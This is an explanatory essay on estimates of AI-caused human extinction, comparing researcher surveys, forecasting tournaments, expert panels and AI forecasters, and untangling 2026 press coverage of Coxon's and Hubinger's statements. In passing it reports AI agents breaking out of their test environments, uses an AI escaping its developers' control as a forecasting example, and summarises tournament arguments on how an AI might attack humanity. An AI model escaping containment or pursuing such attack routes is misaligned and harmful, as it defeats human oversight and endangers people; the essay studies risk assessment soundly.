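Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked forum users for figures more recent than those from 2023 (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that the new results should be out soon. The journal version of the paper, published three months later, covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

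Hanania cites an unnamed survey "from December 2024" in which the quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. If these are right, the typical researcher became more worried after 2023, but their source is unclear. The report that AI Impacts (2024) published that month is about how to analyse the timeline forecasts in its earlier surveys, and the quartiles don't match any of the 2023 questions. Only the control question had a median of 10%, and the middle half of its answers spanned 29 percentage points, compared with 24 in Hanania's figures. The quartiles could come from the unreleased 2024 survey, but readers can't rely on them as the current figure without knowing who answered or what the question was.

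The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents who expect an extremely negative effect, about ten of the 103, so it isn't comparable to the 9% from 2023, which is the average probability that people gave to such an effect. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of utopia could sincerely tell Cybernews that they expect a good effect.

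The poll did find plenty of concern about self-improving AI. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted, but the samples and questions are too different to tell by how much.

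### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the most important ones to produce the statements.

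The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Growiec and Prettner divide experts the same way.

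The clusters are only loose tendencies. Field connected two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some views also cut across the divide. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% of the sample agreed with both.

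Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different final goals will pursue many of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This is a central reason for expecting AI to seek power, yet 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which contradicts this.) A third knew as little about the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that teaching these concepts should come first in communicating about AI safety.

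That conclusion assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry, which a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show. People who are already worried may read more about AI safety, or a job in the field may attract worried people and then teach them the vocabulary. Someone could also learn what instrumental convergence means and find it unconvincing.

The way Field found his respondents could have produced some of the correlation too. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, with which he was also affiliated. Even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among academics and also among safety researchers, adding a few safety researchers who were high on both to a large group of academics who were lower on both would create a correlation across the whole sample.

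On average, safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. This is a big gap, but it seems that only seven safety researchers answered, because 1.57 is 11/7 rounded to two decimal places, and the group's averages for the other eight statements are also whole numbers of sevenths.

An experiment would be better evidence about cause, and Field included a small one in the survey. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages (three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI), then rated the statements again. Random assignment removes the problem of worried people choosing what to read. But the experiment tests the effect of a few minutes' reading, which may be quite different from the effect of knowing the subject well.

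### Who answered

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If all of them had answered 0%, the mean on the 100-year question would have been about 2% instead of 14.4%. That is implausible, but it shows how much the mean could change if the people who didn't answer hold different views from those who did.

Grace defends the sample. A 15% response rate is fairly normal for a survey this large, and a similar one in 2025 had a rate of 4%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end.

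She also checked respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This seems to rule out the most common suspicion, that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure. Researchers who delete every email about the future of AI may still hold different views.

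The defence also works better for the median than for the mean. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is also 5% because so many people gave exactly that answer. The mean, however, depends heavily on how many very worried people took part.

Some of the known biases point in opposite directions. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond too, but they gave higher estimates of risk. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI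 down.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a version of the general question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since the audience came because of the topic, but also to changes in wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress.

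### How wording changes the answers

The control question should have had the lowest answers of the three, or at least not the highest. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so this cannot be more likely than the event in the general question. Yet the mean answer was 19.4% for the control question and 16.2% for the general one, and the control question's median was twice as high. The gap in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a similar gap. Respondents probably thought of a way that things could go wrong when they read the phrase "human inability to control". This is another example of the conjunction fallacy, here among thousands of people with technical training.

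The long-run question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, and it counts any extremely bad outcome, with extinction only as an example. Both differences should make the answers higher than on the general question, but the mean was lower, at 9% compared with 16.2%. The medians were the same. Respondents to the long-run question had to divide probability among five outcomes, which may have discouraged very high answers.

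Wording also affects answers to questions about technology. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116. If machines could do every task, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take about seventy more years.

The most extreme case comes from a study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues discuss. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of AI extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers are as suggestible, their 5% estimate might result mostly from being asked for a percentage.

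Grace doubts that respondents meant much less than they wrote. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had also meant a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably considered other unlikely events, gave somewhat higher risks than the rest. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that respondents had a settled probability in mind before anyone asked, and the results for the control question suggest that many did not.

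Critics also object to the subject of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey's framing and the growing focus on AI extinction within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Critics say this focus distracts from the discrimination and the violations of privacy and labour rights that AI already causes. The survey did ask about ordinary harms, though, and half the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. The most common serious worry was false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

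Of the respondents who were asked, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on extinction

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists often forecast badly even in their own subject. One forecast already looks poor. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. A single early success cannot refute a forecast of even odds by 2050, but this is a large miss on a question close to the respondents' own work.

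This doesn't show whether respondents' extinction figures are too high or too low. They already thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive within 25 years, so faster progress would hardly change the chance that it arrives within a hundred. Faster progress would matter more if it left less time to solve alignment, but respondents don't seem to have made that connection. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean answer to the general extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%.

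Knowing how AI works helps with some steps of the argument for doom more than others. Researchers are well placed to judge whether future systems will seek power, for example. The median respondent gave this trait less than an even chance of appearing in any leading system by 2043, and gave the other ten traits in the survey at least an even chance. But researchers have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a disaster, or of what an AI would need to defeat an army.

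Most of them haven't studied the question closely, either. Only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace correctly uses this to show that activists did not dominate the survey, but it also means that the typical answer came from someone who had barely considered the problem. Field's finding about instrumental convergence is further evidence of this. Seniority made little difference to the answers. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those whose work had over 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field.

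Grace's case for the survey is more modest than many of the headlines about it. She argues that the answers disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. She also argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that it is better to use the guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated ones of whoever is in charge. She regards the percentages as rough estimates and a reason to investigate further. Superforecasters, who have the forecasting record that AI researchers lack, gave a median probability of only 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

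## Asking forecasters: tournaments, prediction platforms and AI forecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within about two years. Tournament organisers could then score everyone's probabilities and reward the people who did best. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way, because no one would be alive to do it if extinction happened.

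The usual scoring formula shows how badly this distorts the incentives. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability someone reports and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability, p, equals the forecaster's actual belief, q, so people do best by reporting what they believe. But if the event is extinction, nobody would be left to be penalized when it happens. Only the second term, (1 − q)p², still counts, and it is smallest when p is 0, whatever q is. Someone who believes the risk is 10% would expect a penalty of 0.009 for saying so and no penalty for saying 0%.

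Even if forecasters were all honest, it would be hard to tell whose forecasts are better. In 2022, superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. After 78 years, this result would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favor by a factor of only 1.03, which is very little evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant one.

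### Substitutes for waiting

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, has tried several ways around the problem. One is reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gives a probability and also predicts what other groups of forecasters will answer. The organisers can check those predictions as soon as everyone has finished, and pay for accuracy. They hope that if the other groups are well informed and trying hard, the best guess at their answers is also the best guess at the truth.

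But people can also do well by knowing what others tend to think. If all the participants expect the others to say 0.4%, each earns the most by predicting 0.4%, even one with good evidence that the risk is 5%. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest with this flaw, in which the prize goes to whoever picks the faces that the other judges pick.

Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters, which people would survive to check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In May and June 2026, it asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters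 and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035, early enough for most of them to check their forecasts.

Harford likes this approach because smaller losses might reveal something about larger ones. They might, but a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 16 million times as deadly as one that killed 50 people. A disaster with a few thousand victims might mean that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it might make a larger disaster less likely by frightening governments into preventing one. Some of the panel's forecasters expected this kind of warning to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population.

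A third method is to identify near-term events that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions about such events. For example, someone with a p(doom) of 10% might raise it to 20% if an AI escaped its developers' control by 2030, and lower it to 5% otherwise. Those numbers are consistent if the person thinks the escape has a one-third chance of happening, since a third of 20% plus two thirds of 5% is 10%. In 2030 they will know whether to raise or lower their estimate, but nothing that happens that year can show that 20% was the right figure.

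### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's largest attempt to put these ideas into practice was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. Long-range questions used reciprocal scoring, and participants could earn money for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge, the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups to converge on good estimates.

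They did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
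| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament called the first event a catastrophe and the second extinction, so an outcome with a few thousand survivors would still count as extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was nearly six times as high.

The written arguments covered both whether dangerous AI would arrive and whether it could cause human extinction. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves, and to keep AI away from critical systems because giving it control would look risky. Worried forecasters replied that people would give it control anyway because that would be so much more efficient. They said possible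 methods of attack included engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and disrupting supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once.

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25%. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and little about whether one would kill everybody, including people in remote villages.

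The superforecasters also considered AI a real danger. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked participants to divide an imaginary extra $10,000 among the major risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why so few people changed their minds

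Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants had been looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. The most worried participants made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

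Participants offered more ordinary explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said that long comment threads were a poor way to discuss something so complicated and that they had wanted to arrange calls. Another said they had waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. A participant writing on Astral Codex Ten was apparently counted among the superforecasters but didn't think they deserved to be. They recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not end unless God decided it.

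The 3% figure may be a poor guide to what AI experts in general believed in 2022. Only about 30 people answered the question, and the experts who took part may not have been typical. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to take the risk of extinction from AI more seriously than most. The dropout rate was also higher among experts, at 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas.

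Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the best fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%. If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting the distant future, the true risk may be lower than 0.38%. But the best fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher just because they knew each other's views.

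Very small probabilities are also hard to express consistently. In the institute's own survey of the public, college graduates' estimates fell almost a million-fold when they answered in odds. An institute employee thought the effect would be much smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousand-fold drop would transform the results, and no one had tested how large the effect was for superforecasters.

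### The follow-up between concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the concerned participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their forecasts closer. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one point.

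Conditional probability makes that less surprising. Suppose both groups think there is a 50% chance of some alarming event by 2030. If it happens, the concerned group's P(doom) will be 30% and the sceptics' 0.2%; if it doesn't, they will be 10% and 0.04%. The gap will be either 29.8 or 9.96 points, which averages to 19.88, the same as the gap today. As long as the concerned group remains more worried, a near-term question will narrow the gap on average only if the groups disagree about how likely the event is. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least concerned forecasters had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so there may not have been many useful disagreements to find.

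The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100, while the concerned group's is twice theirs.

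Because both the deadline and the event changed, we can't tell from these answers which change mattered more to the sceptics. They might expect the same disasters as the concerned group, but much later, or they might expect misery without extinction. A person with a p(doom) of 0.12% may still think there is nearly a one in three chance that AI will eventually do terrible harm, so the 0.12% doesn't mean that the sceptics consider AI safe.

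### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus is a website that combines and scores forecasts, which anyone can make. As of March 2026, it put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. The AI figure is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38% and the same as the AI experts' 3% in 2022. The institute's account of the tournament listed an older Metaculus estimate of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The site's users may have become more worried since then, though the two estimates may not come from identical questions.

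People who forecast extinction on Metaculus have the usual incentive to say 0%, so a figure as high as 5% suggests that many of them ignore that incentive. They also choose which questions to answer, so the figure may reflect the views of people who already find extinction interesting.

LEAP's figures are more recent, but they concern the deaths of a tenth of humanity instead of extinction. Specifically, AI has to kill, within five years, more than a tenth of everyone who was living when those years began. The panel's experts answered in general and also on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 turns out to be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The last row of the table comes from AI forecasters and uses nearly the same event:

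| Median chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI forecasters, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The risk for 2050 and 2100 is roughly five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference only as roughly fivefold. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The experts' low figures may also assume that governments will act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release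 of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The table's figures are for the risk of catastrophe, not extinction. If extinction made up 18% to 25% of that risk, as the tournament's medians suggest, LEAP's 5% by 2100 would imply about a 1% chance of extinction, and the AI forecasters' 12.3% would imply about 2% or 3%. But the table also leaves out futures in which AI permanently disempowers people without killing a tenth of them. The institute planned to cover AI's benefits in the panel's next round, and those results may come closer to a p(zoom).

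### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

The panel's first report, in November 2025, drew criticism for how it presented an earlier question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The panellists had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, but the report treated their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

These are different quantities, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote is different from their chance of winning. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario. Someone who thought there was a 25% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would agree about it might also answer 25%, so a reader couldn't tell from that answer which view the panellist held.

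A reader raised the problem in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of the error. The institute then revised the report and the post. The error does not affect the 2026 forecasts for slow and rapid progress, because each forecast assumes that its scenario has happened. But it does make the original vote shares unsuitable as weights for combining those forecasts.

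### AI systems as forecasters

The last row of the table comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026. Four leading AI models forecast a range of disasters, and a public dashboard shows the median of their answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines the main event as a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, with AI as the proximate cause. Other questions cover the disempowerment of humanity and smaller losses, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

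Harford's column, published twelve days after the launch, gave the AI figure for 2050 as under 5%, while the institute's announcement gave 6%. He may have read a later version of the dashboard, which changes whenever the models make new forecasts. His figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, the same as at the launch.

The four models' risk estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must have averaged 6%, and neither can have been below about 4.5%. Fable 5.1's estimate was therefore at least three times Opus 5's, although Anthropic built both.

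The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, reporting that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* disputes such comparisons. The company, which certifies superforecasters, says it has an open invitation to the leading AI companies for a proper contest and that none has accepted. It sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but a direct contest would be a reasonable way to test the claim.

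As with people, even a clear win for the AIs would not show that they can forecast the distant future, because the test questions are resolved soon. Astral Codex Ten lists long-range forecasting among several abilities that nobody has yet shown AIs to have. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Its researchers expected the AIs to improve gradually but still thought they were worse than top superforecasters. To test whether AIs can predict the effects of a choice, the institute is using a strategy game in which it can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

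AI forecasters may also just repeat what people have written. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In the original survey, nine tenths of the AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

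Kauk thinks this apparent consensus is probably an average of human opinion, altered by how companies train their models. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate but raised the upper end of its plausible range. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models identify more dangers, or because they were trained on more of the same writing. The 10% isn't directly comparable to AIRO's figures, because it has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

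### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasters did badly on AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

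The experts did better on AI because they expected more change, but the same expectation made their forecasts worse on climate technology. By 2024, machines were capturing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than forecasts that simply assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend.

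Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked the past 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but the score had reached 94% in September.

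The largest surprise was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

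Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on several other benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Todd writes that his own forecasts also improved once he realised the faster trend since 2024 would continue.

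It is also unclear how many separate mistakes the forecasters made. AI abilities tend to improve together, so someone who misjudged the overall pace would get the mathematics, coding and revenue questions all wrong. Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten therefore see one large correlated error and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that larger models will keep getting better.

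### What these errors mean for extinction forecasts

People who expect AI to come slowly have a reason to give low extinction figures, so a forecaster who was wrong about the pace should probably raise their p(doom). Among respondents to the tournament's closing survey, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI had arrived by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

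Even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would therefore have raised the superforecasters' estimate only to about 1%. The experts' estimate would still have been six times as high, down from nine times, so most of the disagreement must have come from other questions, such as whether an advanced AI would want to harm people and whether it could. With a deadline of 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%, which fits the follow-up's finding that the groups are closer over long periods.

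AGI in 2030 may be more dangerous than AGI in 2070, because people would have less time to prepare. LEAP's rapid scenario is a better guide to early AGI than its general forecast. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, twice the general figure. AIRO's combined forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 also rose, by a factor of 1.42, when each model assumed that AI abilities in March 2027 would be near the high end of its forecast.

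Forecasters' record on capabilities is also weak evidence about whether they misjudge the consequences of AI. Todd notes that most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though it became much more capable than they had predicted. A superforecaster could cite this as evidence that society absorbs new abilities slowly. A worried expert could answer that an AI takeover would not require companies to reorganise around AI first.

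The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This is the most direct test of whether good forecasters have better views about extinction. The result undermines the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but it doesn't favour the experts either.

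The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

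## Reading and combining the numbers individuals give

Participants in surveys and tournaments all answer the same question, but public figures choose their own, so anyone using their numbers has to find out what each person was estimating. In September 2026, press reports mixed up two people's statements within days.

### Who said what in September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his thread, which contains no percentage.

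The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later added that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that the >10% figure was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

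Coxon therefore gave a deadline of about 2030 but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the period to 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, although the article credits Hubinger with the figure and gives his ten-year deadline. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, but he still worked there. GZERO Media changed "more than 10%" to "around 10%".

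Three days after resigning, Coxon estimated a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). Hubinger gave the same deadline but did not state that condition. Coxon also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

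Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Other AI laboratory staff publicly agreed with him. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was frightened by the pace of progress but said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, GZERO Media reports, but President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China.

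### Ten figures and what they refer to

The table lists some of the best-known estimates, newest first. The 2024 figures are old, from before AI agents broke out of their test environments and AI solved famous problems in mathematics.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, October 2026 | 5% to 50% | People doom themselves, with AI as a cause | None | None stated |
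| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | None | Superintelligence is created |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | Companies don't change course |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Yann LeCun, quoted in September 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, undefined | None | None stated |
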